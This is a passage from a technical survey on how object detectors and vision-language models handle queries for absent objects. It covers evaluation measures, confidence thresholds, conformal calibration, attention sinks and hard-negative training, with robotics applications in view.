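The detector returned a total of 12 boxes for the four absent queries that got any, because it can return several boxes for one query. Most of the measures can be calculated directly from these counts.

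| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False detections per absent query | boxes returned for absent queries ÷ absent queries | 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 |
| Rejection rate (S) | absent queries with no box ÷ absent queries | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 |
| Recall (R) | present referents found ÷ present referents | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 |
| Joint accuracy | (present queries answered with the right box + absent queries with no box) ÷ all queries | 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73 |
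| Harmonic mean | 2RS ÷ (R + S) | 0.96 ÷ 1.4 = 0.69 |

**False detections per absent query** is an average count, not a true rate, and can exceed 1, as it does here. It should be reported with the rejection rate, because systems with the same average can behave very differently on a robot. If one query had produced all 12 boxes and the other nine had produced none, the average would still be 1.2, but the rejection rate would be 0.9 instead of 0.6.

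**AP at a fixed false-detection level** makes detectors with different score scales comparable. First choose a tolerable level f of false detections per absent query. Then find the lowest threshold t at which the detector stays within f, discard all boxes below t, and compute AP on the present queries with what is left:

AP at level f = AP of the boxes with score ≥ t, where t is the lowest threshold that gives at most f false detections per absent query

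If all present queries in the example are pooled into one ranking and the two wrong boxes score lower than the 16 right ones, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.8, so AP is 0.80 at the original threshold. Setting f to 0.1 allows one false box over the ten absent queries. If the threshold that removes the other 11 also removes 7 right boxes, 9 remain, and AP at this level is 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45. Making false detections rare therefore lowers AP from 0.80 to 0.45, a drop that ordinary AP doesn't show.

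**Joint accuracy** depends on the mix of present and absent queries. With 30% of their queries absent, Ma and colleagues report 0.606 for a system that always returns a box. Its boxes are right for 86.6% of the present queries, and 0.7 × 0.866 = 0.606. On SA-Co/Gold, a system that never returned a box would be right on 84.4% of the queries. Yang and colleagues use a version of joint accuracy, which they call precision, and hold that a higher value always means a better model. But on FineCops-Ref, with three present queries for each absent one, two of their training methods tie at 64.3% even though one rejects 74.8% of absent queries and the other 47.6%. With equal numbers of present and absent queries, the first would lead by 9 points.

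The harmonic mean of recall and rejection rate doesn't change with the mix of present and absent objects in the test. It is useful for robot search because it is zero both for a system that always abstains and for one that never does. But it gives missed objects and false detections equal weight, and a robot that handles boiling water may need a different balance.

SA-Co's **image-level presence measure**, written IL_MCC, asks only whether the system returned a box when it should have. MCC stands for Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Let TP be the number of present queries with any box, FN the present queries with none, FP the absent queries with any box and TN the absent queries with none. Carion and colleagues define:

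IL_MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The example has TP = 18, FN = 2, FP = 4 and TN = 6, so:

IL_MCC = (18 × 6 − 4 × 2) ÷ √(22 × 20 × 10 × 8) = 100 ÷ 187.6 = 0.53

The result can range from −1 to 1. If a system always returns a box, or never does, the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, which by convention counts as 0. This measure ignores where the box is, so TP includes the two present queries with only a wrong box. Carion and colleagues therefore multiply the result by an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for the boxes or outlines on present queries. They then multiply the product by 100. Here F1 is 2 × 16 ÷ (18 + 20) = 0.84 if the right boxes fit closely, and the combined score is about 45.

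Recall and rejection rate, measured at the same threshold, are the first numbers to ask for when choosing a detector for a robot. A single combined number can't show whether the robot will miss objects that are present or detect ones that are absent.

### Why one model rejects 77% of absent queries and another test finds 0%

Yang and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-4B, a small VLM from 2025, rejects 77.2% of the queries for absent objects in gRefCOCO's validation set and 70.2% in each of its two test sets. Li and colleagues find that the same model rejects none of the 201 such queries in GroundingME.

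The 0% can't be explained by a missing option, because GroundingME's prompt permits an empty answer. It asks for a box around the object that a statement describes, with every detail accurate. It allows at most one box and specifies a null value in place of coordinates if nothing matches. Yang and colleagues quote the instruction "If the object does not exist, output: There are none." They give it for training and don't quote the wording they used to test the untrained model, so it's unclear whether that test also allowed an empty answer.

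The form of the empty answer could still matter, since a plain sentence may be easier for a model to produce than a null inside a coordinate format. Li and colleagues tried five prompts on the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, which also rejects nothing on GroundingME with the standard prompt. Its accuracy over the whole benchmark was 31.4%, with a spread of 2 points across the prompts. Absent queries make up a fifth of the benchmark, so a prompt that raised the rejection rate to 70% would have added about 14 points. The spread is too small for any of the five to have come close to that.

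The queries themselves are a better explanation. GroundingME's descriptions have a median length of 40 words, and the annotators took most of the objects from classes with more than five examples in the picture. A description with one wrong detail therefore still fits some object in nearly every other respect. gRefCOCO extends RefCOCO, whose phrases average 3.6 words, so one wrong word is a larger part of the phrase. Qwen3-VL-4B's rejection rate on FineCops-Ref, which uses edited phrases, falls in between, at 58.3% of absent queries. Using a larger model doesn't seem to help. The largest Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, also rejects none of GroundingME's absent queries, and its 65.7% on gRefCOCO's validation set is worse than the small model's result.

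A VLM may also detect the mismatch and still return a box. Li and colleagues show two reasoning texts that the largest Qwen3-VL model wrote about the child in the white shirt. In one, it lists the sleeves and trousers as not matching the description and outputs null. In the other, it lists the same differences but allows for the description being wrong, and boxes the child. This guess would often be reasonable in conversation, since people do misdescribe things, but the prompt had ruled it out.

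Changing the task can make more difference than rewording it. When Ma and colleagues asked a VLM a yes-or-no question about edited phrases released with GroundingME, it rejected 87 to 91% of them. These phrases were probably the shorter RefCOCOg edits, not the 201 long descriptions, so the result isn't directly comparable to the 0%. It is still far above Qwen3-VL-8B's 30.5% rejection rate on RefCOCOg edits when asked for a box.

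People can usually tell when a GroundingME query describes an absent object. In a check on 100 items, 51 of them with absent objects, people judged 91% correctly. Li and colleagues report 88.24% precision and 93.75% recall for identifying the absent ones, but these figures fit the counts only if precision and recall are switched. In that case, people correctly rejected 45 of the 51, or 88%.

A rejection rate from a paper or a vendor therefore means little without the exact prompt and a sample of the absent queries. If the sampled queries are all like "tractor" on a photograph of a dog, the rate doesn't measure how often the detector rejects queries for absent blue mugs.

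### When the "absent" object is in the picture

A phrase moved to a new picture can fit it by accident. "A man in a black shirt", for example, describes someone in many street photographs. Ma and colleagues built a small set of requests that need some reasoning, such as finding something to cut paper with, and paired some of them with different pictures. In a third of these swaps, the new picture also satisfied the request. A system that returned the right object in those cases would be marked wrong.

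Let e be the share of supposedly absent queries that in fact have a referent. A perfect system returns boxes for those and rejects the rest, so its measured rejection rate is 1 − e. If e is one third, it scores 67%, while a system that never returns anything scores 100%. These labeling errors matter most when rejection rates are high. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a test can't distinguish a system with a true rejection rate of 99% from one with a true rate of 96%.

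Editing a phrase doesn't guarantee that it becomes false either. OVDEval makes negatives by swapping position words, so "left" may become "front", but a mug to the left of a kettle can also be in front of it. Yao and colleagues had annotators remove pictures with ambiguous labels for this reason. Erasing an object can leave another of the same kind elsewhere in the picture, and it can be unclear what belongs to a category. Guo and colleagues dropped 5 of 120 pairs from one dataset because the meaning was ambiguous.

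The three annotators that Carion and colleagues used sometimes disagreed about whether a phrase applied at all, for example whether a vehicle was a "Jeep", and some disagreements like this have no right answer. IL_MCC is 0.87 when one randomly chosen annotator's answers are scored against another's, and 0.99 when the best-agreeing pair is used for each phrase. A detector that scores 0.87 against a single annotator may therefore be as good as a person, and a higher score may only reflect that annotator's habits.

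If there is no time to check every absent query twice, it is best to start with those for which some system returned a box, since these are more likely to be mislabelled. The check should cover boxes from all the systems being compared, and the checkers should not know which system drew which box. Correcting only the errors that hurt one's own detector would raise its score without changing its rivals' scores.

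## Setting the confidence threshold

Raising the confidence threshold is the simplest way to reduce false detections, because it changes one number and needs no retraining. It also discards some correct boxes, since detectors give some absent objects higher scores than some present ones. This loss is small for a few detectors, but for many it is large enough to make a strict threshold impractical.

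### The accuracy lost at a strict threshold

Ruis and colleagues measured the loss on LVIS MiniVal, a smaller validation set taken from LVIS, by giving each detector one class name at a time. The table gives the average precision (AP) of unmodified detectors with no limit on false detections and at four fixed levels of false detections per absent query. Swin-T, Swin-B and Swin-L are image encoders of increasing size.

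| Detector | Design | AP, no limit | AP at 0.25 | AP at 0.1 | AP at 0.05 | AP at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmDet-Turbo | Early fusion | 0.228 | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.075 | 0.035 |
| GLIP Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.333 | 0.257 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.116 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.396 | 0.211 | 0.141 | 0.098 | 0.037 |
| MM-Grounding DINO Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.407 | 0.257 | 0.184 | 0.148 | 0.076 |
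| LLMDet Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.464 | 0.258 | 0.195 | 0.140 | 0.045 |
| LLMDet Swin-B | Early fusion | 0.466 | 0.218 | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.047 |
| LLMDet Swin-L | Early fusion | 0.488 | 0.340 | 0.263 | 0.218 | 0.113 |
| YOLO-World L | Late interaction | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.238 | 0.189 |
| OV-DINO Swin-T | Late interaction | 0.349 | 0.336 | 0.325 | 0.316 | 0.274 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, LLMDet Swin-B returns an average of 2.4 false detections per absent query. Raising the threshold enough to reduce that average to 0.05 cuts its AP from 0.466 to 0.125. For the same target, OV-DINO's AP falls only from 0.349 to 0.316.

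A limit on false detections can therefore reverse a ranking. LLMDet Swin-B has almost twice the AP of YOLO-World with no limit, but only slightly more than half at a limit of 0.05. If one false detection for every four absent queries is acceptable, LLMDet Swin-L matches OV-DINO. It makes sense to choose the limit before comparing detectors.

No threshold avoids these losses, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. Suppose a kettle scores 0.6 for "red mug" in one photograph, and a red mug in dim light scores 0.5 in another. Any threshold that rejects the kettle also rejects the mug. Separating the two requires changing the scores, which is how attention sinks help the early-fusion detectors in this table.

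### Older detectors and longer lists of names

The same trade-off appears in detectors from 2021 to 2023. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) ran seven of them twice on each of 4,952 COCO images. One run used all 80 class names, and the other used only the names of classes absent from the image, so every box it produced was an error. They then looked for confidence thresholds that would separate the correct boxes in the 80-class run from the errors in the absent-class run.

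With the threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct boxes, only 22% of the accepted boxes were correct, even for the best detector. Raising the threshold until 95% of the accepted boxes were correct made every detector lose more than half of its correct boxes. These figures are worse than a robot looking for one mug would get, because each image came with dozens of absent names at once. The detectors produced between 100,000 and 1.5 million errors in total, most of them presumably with low scores.

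Miller and colleagues found that the detectors' main weakness was giving low scores to correct boxes, whereas image classifiers more often gave high scores to wrong answers. They found no clear link between ordinary accuracy and the ability to reject absent objects. ViLD, the most accurate of the seven detectors on COCO, was the worst at separating correct boxes from errors.

Adding names to the prompt, so that the kettle can match "kettle" instead of "red mug", may not solve the problem. Miller and colleagues tested longer lists on the ImageNet dataset, using classifiers, which label a whole picture. They added related nouns from WordNet, a database of words organised by meaning. As the list grew, the classifiers became worse both at naming pictures whose class was on the list and at rejecting pictures whose class was not. A likely reason is that each new name can outscore the right one,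 and can also wrongly match a picture whose own class is still missing.

For detectors, they added nonsense words such as "braxl", or random vectors in place of words, and threw out any box that matched one of these best. The results varied widely:

| Detector and addition | Errors before and after | Right boxes before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR, 100 random words | 1,485,600 → 239,118 | 15,818 → 13,433 |
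| ViLD, 100 random words | 1,485,600 → 1,088,725 | 16,011 → 15,772 |
| VLDet, 5 random vectors | 112,954 → 1,382 | 14,751 → 8,464 |
| Detic, 100 random vectors | 495,200 → 0 | 14,670 → 371 |

With the threshold set so that 95% of accepted boxes were correct, OV-DETR kept 56% of its correct boxes, up from 47%. ViLD fell from 15% to 10% on the same measure, even though it made fewer errors. This suggests that the nonsense words removed mostly low-scoring errors that a threshold would have caught anyway. Detic stopped making errors by rejecting nearly everything. Using nonsense words this way needs testing on the particular detector, with recall measured alongside errors.

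### The share of absent queries and the cost of a mistake

The best threshold also depends on how often people ask for things that aren't there. Consider an invented detector with two possible thresholds. The low one gives 90% recall but returns a box for 60% of absent queries, and the high one gives 70% recall and returns a box for 10% of them. For simplicity, each query gets at most one box, and an object that is present gets either the right box or none. Out of 1,000 requests, the results are:

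| Absent queries | Threshold | Right boxes | Wrong boxes | Missed objects | Share of boxes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Low | 450 | 300 | 50 | 40% |
| 500 | High | 350 | 50 | 150 | 12.5% |
| 100 | Low | 810 | 60 | 90 | 6.9% |
| 100 | High | 630 | 10 | 270 | 1.6% |

All four rows use the same detector. When a tenth of the queries name absent objects, most boxes are correct even at the low threshold, and using the high threshold prevents 50 wrong boxes but misses 180 more objects. When half of the queries name absent objects, the high threshold prevents 250 wrong boxes and misses 100 more objects.

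Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let a be the share of queries that are absent, and let a wrong action cost c times as much as a missed object. Moving from the low threshold to the high one adds (0.9 − 0.7)(1 − a) missed objects per request and prevents (0.6 − 0.1)a wrong actions. The high threshold pays when

0.5ac > 0.2(1 − a), or c > 0.4(1 − a)/a

If half the queries are for absent objects, the high threshold is better when a wrong action is more than 0.4 times as bad as a missed object, which is true for almost any robot. If a tenth of the queries are for absent objects, a wrong action has to be more than 3.6 times as bad, and if one in a hundred are, more than 39.6 times. At a tenth, the high threshold is easily justified for a robot that might bring someone a kettle of boiling water. The low threshold is probably better for an annotation tool in which a person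 deletes wrong boxes with one click but has to draw missing ones by hand.

The robot could also ignore the detector and never fetch anything. Compared with that, the high threshold adds 0.7(1 − a) fetched objects and 0.1a wrong actions per request, so it is worth using only if c < 7(1 − a)/a. When half the queries name absent objects, this limit is 7, the ratio of right boxes to wrong ones in the table. If a wrong action is then worse than seven missed objects, neither threshold is good enough for the robot to act on, and it needs a stricter threshold, better scores or a separate check.

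### Choosing a threshold for a particular system

Benchmark papers usually pick one threshold per detector. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026), a study of segmentation models, follows the method of the SAM 3 paper. It tries every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, keeps the one with the best combined score on LVIS, and uses it unchanged on its own benchmark. This gives 0.2 for OWLv2 and 0.15 for YOLO-World. The method treats the compared models alike, but the resulting values suit LVIS pictures and the weights in that score. A robot's developer has other pictures and other costs, and can choose a threshold as follows:

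1. Use the scenes set aside for tuning, with both present and absent queries, and run the detector at a very low threshold, so that you can try higher ones on the saved boxes without running it again.
2. Estimate a from logs of real requests. The share in the test set is a poor substitute, since testers choose it for convenience.
3. For each candidate threshold, measure M, the share of present queries with no box; W, the share with only a wrong box; and F, the share of absent queries with any box. The expected cost per request is (1 − a)(M + cW) + acF. Choose the threshold with the lowest cost.
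4. Repeat this for each type of query that the software can recognise from the text alone, such as a bare noun, a noun with a colour, or a phrase with a relation. "Hard negative" can't be one of the types, because recognising one requires knowing what is in the picture.
5. Measure recall and rejection rate on scenes that played no part in the choice.
6. Repeat the measurement after any change of prompt, camera, room or model version.

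The wording of a prompt can change detection scores substantially. In tests of detectors on plants, *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) found that the same object may score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another, so a threshold of 0.35 would accept it only with the first prompt. The study selects thresholds on computer-generated images, which come with labels, and applies them to real photographs. This is a reasonable start for a developer who has no labelled photographs, but only a check on labelled real photographs can show whether the threshold works for them.

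A quick recheck can use 100 independent absent queries. If a threshold lets through 10% of absent queries on average, 17 or more of the 100 would produce boxes only about one time in fifty. Seeing that many after a camera change is good reason to choose the threshold again. Recall needs a separate recheck because a new camera may also lower the scores of present objects.

### Conformal calibration

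A threshold that gave 10% false detections on the tuning data may give more in use, partly because it was fitted to a small sample. Conformal calibration corrects for this by choosing a slightly stricter threshold, and its guarantee holds for any detector and any sample size.

To limit false detections, take n absent queries from the tuning data and choose an error level α. Let k(t) be the number of these queries that still get a box at threshold t. Then use the lowest t for which

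(k(t) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 absent queries and α = 0.1, at most 9 of them may get a box. This works because a new absent query from the same source as the others is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 queries are ranked by the highest score the detector gives each. The new query gets a box only if it ranks in the top 10, and the chance of that is 10%.

The guarantee holds on average over possible tuning sets. With 99 queries, the true rate for any one threshold typically lies within about 3 percentage points of 10%. A stricter version of the guarantee holds with a stated probability. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes such a rule for classifiers, which also picks the threshold from the ranked scores of one class. Being 95% sure that the true rate is at most 10% requires a threshold that allows boxes for only 4 of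 the 99 queries.

Most conformal work on detectors limits missed objects instead. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the confidence threshold, then adds margins to the boxes and extra candidate labels. Its general rule replaces k(t) with the sum of any loss that stays between 0 and 1 and never increases as the threshold moves in one direction. For the threshold, it uses losses that grow when the threshold discards boxes for real objects. The method does not bound false positives, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes in its review of this line of work. A product described as "conformally calibrated" may therefore have a guarantee about missed objects but none about false detections.

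Calibrating for both error rates may be impossible. The invented detector misses at most 10% of present objects only at its low threshold, and it returns boxes for at most 10% of absent ones only at its high threshold. Conformal calibration only selects a threshold, so it can't give this detector both properties.

A threshold that meets its target on average can also fail often on one type of query. Suppose five in six absent queries are easy and 2% of them get a box, while one in six is a hard negative and half of those get a box. The overall rate is 10%, which meets a 10% target, yet a robot asked for an absent red mug would accept a blue one half the time. Calibrating each recognisable type of query separately helps, but each type needs its own data. The formula requires at least 19 absent queries per type for a 5% level and 99 for a 1% level. At those minimums, the threshold must be strict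 enough that none of the calibration queries gets a box.

### Guarantees for models that write their answers

A VLM's text answer has no score, so calibration needs a substitute. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) builds one for models that click on screenshots. It samples ten answers to each request and measures how widely the clicks scatter. On labelled requests, it counts how many clicks each candidate limit on scatter would accept and how many of those are wrong. From these counts it computes an upper bound on the true error rate for each limit, then picks the loosest limit whose bound is at most α. With high probability, at most a share α of the accepted clicks will be wrong.

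The bound accounts for small samples. For example, to claim an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 59 accepted clicks with no mistakes. In one experiment with α = 0.34, Wang and colleagues passed the uncertain requests on to Gemini and got 58.66% of all answers right, 5.38 percentage points more than with Gemini alone. But that α allows about a third of the accepted clicks to be wrong, which is far too weak a guarantee for an agent that might press "Send". The method counts a click as right if it lands on the target, so to cover missing buttons, a developer would have to add requests for them to the labelled data and count every accepted click on those requests as wrong.

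Stricter guarantees can mean abstaining very often. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the VLM LLaVA-1.5 assess statements that an object was in a picture, half of them false. Their filter scored each statement by how much its likelihood fell when a black image replaced the picture. To keep errors below 5% of accepted statements, it had to reject 82% of all statements. A perfect system would reject about half, but this filter accepted only about a third of the true statements. In an experiment with a formal guarantee, it accepted 14% of all statements at the 5% level and 23% at the 10% level.

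On POPE, the same filter accepted far fewer statements when the absent objects were common rather than random. With errors held near 10%, but without a formal guarantee, it accepted 28% of statements in the version with random absent objects, 6% in the version with common ones and 3% in the hardest version.

### When the scene changes

All these guarantees assume that the tuning queries and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if both are drawn at random from the same stream of requests and pictures. It fails if the tuning pictures show a tidy laboratory and the robot works in a cluttered kitchen, where the detector may score absent objects higher. Many frames from one video are also a poor substitute for many scenes, because the frames resemble each other more than they resemble a new scene. For a similar reason, Xu and colleagues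 used one statement per picture in their main test.

Cui and colleagues used labelled items from RefCOCO to set a threshold on an error score computed from a VLM's internal states, with a target of at most 8% wrong boxes among those kept. The guarantee failed on pictures from another dataset, Objects365, for both of the Qwen2.5-VL models they tested. They conclude that the labelled items have to come from the setting where the system will be used.

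A change in the queries can have the same effect even if the images stay the same. In the invented example, 1.6% of the boxes accepted at the high threshold are wrong when a tenth of the queries are for absent objects, and 12.5% are wrong when half are. A guarantee about this share, like the one in SafeGround, would break if people began asking for absent objects more often. A limit on the share of absent-object queries that get a box would still hold, as long as those queries stayed similar.

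Changes to the software can also break the assumption. When Xu and colleagues gave the VLM five enlarged crops of each picture and kept the highest score without changing the threshold, the error rate exceeded its target in all 300 random splits. Extra views can only raise the highest score, whether the object is present or absent. A robot that keeps its best score over several frames has the same problem. Xu and colleagues restored the guarantee by calibrating on scores that included the extra views. With crops taken only in borderline cases, the system accepted 32% of statements at the 10% level, compared with 23% without crops.

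Adding names to the prompt can make a calibrated threshold miss its target. Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, studied segmentation models that give each pixel a set of plausible labels. They calibrated the threshold so that the sets would omit the true label for at most 10% of pixels. When the list of names grew from 150 to 845, the omission rate rose to between 13.8% and 15.4% for four of the five models, because each name's score depended on the other names. For the fifth model, the sets became larger than necessary. In a similar test on three Grounding DINO detectors, the old threshold still met its target, but that target limited missed labels, so the result doesn't show how adding names affects false detections.

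Munim and colleagues removed the score's dependence on the other names in the query by scoring each name against a fixed list of reference names. A robot's developer can get part of the benefit by always querying names one at a time or always including the same extra names. Monitoring the output is a poor alternative. In one of the segmentation models, the average set grew only from 1.91 to 2.16 labels per pixel as the error rate rose to 15.2%. Meeting the target would have required 3.47 labels per pixel. Detecting the failure required pictures labelled with the longer list, which are the same data needed to recalibrate.

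## Changing the detector so that it can report absence

When a detector scores a kettle higher for "red mug" than it scores a real red mug, its scores have to change. Adding neutral tokens to the prompt can change the scores of some early-fusion detectors without any training. Training on queries for absent objects helps more kinds of detector but takes data and computing time. SAM 3 combines such training with a separate estimate of whether the object is in the image.

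### Adding attention sinks to the prompt

Attention sinks are the meaningless tokens that Ruis and colleagues add to the prompt to take up spare attention weight. A sink can also win a box, in the way that "none of the above" can win a multiple-choice question. For the query "tractor", the steps are:

1. Add the sinks to the prompt as extra class names, so that the detector receives "tractor" and, for example, eight sinks.
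2. Give each sink a neutral word embedding, which is the vector that represents a token when it enters the text encoder.
3. Run the detector as usual.
4. Discard every box whose best-matching class is a sink, and apply the confidence threshold to the rest.

Suppose "tractor" scores −2 against the image vector for a dog, and each of the eight sinks scores 0. The softmax then gives "tractor" a weight of

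exp(−2) ÷ (exp(−2) + 8 × exp(0)) = 0.135 ÷ 8.135 = 0.017

The dog's vector takes in 1.7% of the word instead of 100%. Other invented scores show what a good sink has to do. These scores leave out the markers and full stop that Grounding DINO adds to a query, for simplicity.

| Image region | Score of "tractor" | Sinks | Weight on "tractor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −2 | None | 100% |
| Dog | −2 | One at 0 | 12% |
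| Dog | −2 | Eight at 0 | 1.7% |
| Dog | −2 | Eight at −4 | 48% |
| Real tractor | 3 | Eight at 0 | 72% |

If the sinks score too low, much of the attention weight stays on the wrong word, while sinks that score too high would also take weight from the right word. Even well-chosen sinks take some of it. In LLMDet's attention maps, the sinks absorb almost all the attention that previously went to "tractor". The map for "dog" also becomes cleaner, because the background no longer attends to that word.

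### Choosing the sinks for a given detector

Ruis and colleagues found no single starting value that suits every detector.

| Starting value of each sink | Detectors it suits best |
|---|---|
| Random numbers from a normal distribution | The original Grounding DINO |
| The mean of all word embeddings in the vocabulary | GLIP and MM-Grounding DINO, OpenMMLab's version of Grounding DINO |
| The embedding of the string "[()]" | LLMDet |

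Random and mean values both work poorly for LLMDet. The suggested reason is that it was trained with the help of a large language model, and that tokens unlike anything in its training text disrupt how it processes the rest of the prompt. Brackets, by contrast, are common in ordinary sentences and name no object.

The published sample code sets 24 unused vocabulary entries to the mean embedding, but it loads a configuration file named after LLMDet, for which the mean is a poor choice. Anyone who copies the code for LLMDet should use "[()]" instead.

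For a detector that isn't in the table, the starting value can be chosen with a small test. Ruis and colleagues took 64 images from PASCAL VOC, a dataset of 20 common classes, and queried each image for two present and two absent classes. They compared six kinds of sink this way, and the results closely tracked those on the 1,203 classes of LVIS. They tried between 8 and 1,024 images to find the smallest number that gave stable results.

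The test needs only 256 queries for each kind of sink. Half of these queries name absent objects, so a limit of 0.01 false detections per absent query would allow only one false box. A looser limit, such as 0.1, is better for choosing the sinks, and a larger test should then measure how well the chosen ones work.

The number of sinks matters less than their starting value. For LLMDet Swin-T, most of the gain came from the first 8, and about 24 worked best. Using more than the best number never hurt any of the detectors. All the sinks can start from the same value, because the text encoder adds information about each token's position. Training only the sinks on VOC gave no improvement and sometimes made the results worse.

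### What sinks gain and what they cost

The table shows AP on LVIS MiniVal before and after Ruis and colleagues added sinks, with no limit on false detections per absent query and at two limits.

| Detector | AP at 0.01 | AP at 0.05 | AP, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP Swin-T | 0.116 → 0.166 | 0.180 → 0.229 | 0.333 → 0.302 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | 0.037 → 0.073 | 0.098 → 0.152 | 0.396 → 0.359 |
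| MM-Grounding DINO Swin-T | 0.076 → 0.214 | 0.148 → 0.306 | 0.407 → 0.426 |
| LLMDet Swin-T | 0.045 → 0.223 | 0.140 → 0.326 | 0.464 → 0.448 |
| LLMDet Swin-B | 0.047 → 0.222 | 0.125 → 0.349 | 0.466 → 0.499 |
| LLMDet Swin-L | 0.113 → 0.182 | 0.218 → 0.318 | 0.488 → 0.502 |

LLMDet Swin-T gains the most at the strictest limit, where its AP rises fivefold. The original Grounding DINO gains much less, and its AP falls by 0.037 when there is no limit. Even with sinks, it has less than half the AP of OV-DINO at a limit of 0.05 (0.152 against 0.316), so its users may do better to switch detectors.

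Sinks also change the choice between early fusion and late interaction. At a limit of 0.05, LLMDet Swin-B with sinks overtakes OV-DINO, with an AP of 0.349, but at 0.01 OV-DINO still leads, 0.274 to 0.222. A robot that can tolerate one false detection in twenty absent queries could use either, but OV-DINO is the better starting point for one that needs a much lower rate.

The losses come mainly from objects that are present but already had low scores. In one example, LLMDet with sinks no longer detects one of the bicycles in a picture.

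The drop in accuracy can be larger on other data. Ruis and colleagues turned POPE's yes-or-no questions, which use COCO images and classes, into detection queries. LLMDet Swin-T's AP rose from 0.278 to 0.417 at a limit of 0.05, but fell from 0.590 to 0.519 with no limit. Grounding DINO, which had been trained on COCO, stayed at 0.413 at the same 0.05 limit. Both tests use class names, so they don't show whether sinks would stop a detector from boxing a blue mug when the query is "red mug".

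### Training on queries that have no match

Sinks are a workaround for fusion layers that can't ignore a word. Ruis and colleagues would prefer to train new early-fusion detectors with a gate that lets these layers discard irrelevant text. Other developers have kept the layers and changed the training data, pairing images with the names of objects that aren't in them.

Grounding DINO's developers added negative examples when training its later versions, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro and DINO-X, but both models still make confident errors. They are available only through an API, so outside developers can't retrain them or inspect the effect of the negative examples.

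Scores from Carion and colleagues suggest that the newer models improved. On SA-Co/Gold, where most phrases name something absent, DINO-X has a combined box score of 22.5, against 3.4 for the small version of Grounding DINO. The two models differ in other ways, so the negatives may account for only part of the gain.

Carion and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training smaller versions of SAM 3 with different numbers of hard negatives per image. These hard negatives are phrases naming absent objects for which an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly outlined something. The table gives the image-level presence measure IL_MCC and the F1 score for outlining present objects.

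| Hard negatives per image | IL_MCC | F1 on present objects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

Adding five hard negatives per image produces three quarters of the improvement in IL_MCC, and the model outlines objects that are present as well as it did before. These runs omitted the training stage for the presence score, so the gain comes from the data.

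This result weakens Ruis and colleagues' objection that no training set can cover every absent object. A network doesn't need that coverage if it learns a general rule from the hard cases. SAM 3 also mixes text into image features through ordinary cross-attention, so training can evidently suppress many false detections without a redesign of the fusion layers. But the training and test phrases come from similar sources, and a detector may generalise less well to a new kind of image.

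Checking the negatives is the most time-consuming step. When Carion and colleagues timed this work on fine-grained food and drink phrases, annotators who started from the phrase alone took an average of 71 seconds for each phrase whose object was absent. Having them check SAM 3's proposals in separate steps cut this to 30 seconds, and using fine-tuned VLMs for the checks cut it to 6. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 negatives would take one person about 17 hours to check. Negatives make up 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs in SAM 3's high-quality training set.

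A developer can collect hard negatives for another detector in the same way, by running it on images from the robot's surroundings with the names of absent objects and keeping the queries that produce a box. After a person confirms that the objects are absent, the developer can train the detector on a mix of these queries, for which the right answer is no box, and queries for present objects. Without the queries for present objects, the network could learn to reject everything.

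### Fine-tuning a fixed-class detector on near misses

A robot that only looks for a short list of objects may not need free text. For fixed-class detectors, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that modest extra training removes most false detections on unfamiliar objects.

They first asked a language model for categories that resemble the detector's classes without belonging to them, and collected about 2,000 images of these near misses from the Caltech 256 dataset. To remove images that did contain one of the detector's classes, they ran YOLOE, an open-vocabulary detector, with the class names as queries. A false detection by YOLOE only removed a usable image, but a missed object was more serious because training would then teach the detector to ignore a real example.

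They then trained the detector for 20 epochs on its original data plus the new images, treating everything in the new images as background. The loss was the ordinary loss on the original data plus a weighted loss on the near misses. To test each detector, they ran it on 1,000 images of objects similar to its classes and on 1,000 images with dissimilar objects or none. Every box on these images was an error.

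| Detector and original training data | Boxes on similar objects | Boxes on dissimilar images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, street scenes | 701 → 133 | 666 → 85 |
| YOLOv10, everyday objects | 946 → 326 | 440 → 131 |
| Faster R-CNN, street scenes | 2,576 → 394 | 1,634 → 242 |
| Faster R-CNN, everyday objects | 2,150 → 1,201 | 1,335 → 596 |
| RT-DETR, street scenes | 3,145 → 967 | 1,220 → 426 |
| RT-DETR, everyday objects | 2,311 → 964 | 1,589 → 966 |

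The reductions range from 39% to 87% and are larger for detectors trained on street scenes. The YOLO models lost about one percentage point of mean AP on their own classes. The fine-tuned network has the same structure as the original, so it runs at the same speed. Adding a filter that compares each box's features with those of known objects brought the total reduction for YOLO on street scenes to 91%. The filter took 0.3 milliseconds.

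Faster R-CNN needed more adjustment. Wu and colleagues weighted errors on near misses ten times as heavily as other errors, and discarded any box for which "background" was the highest-scoring class. Discarding these boxes lowered mean AP by about one point on its own.

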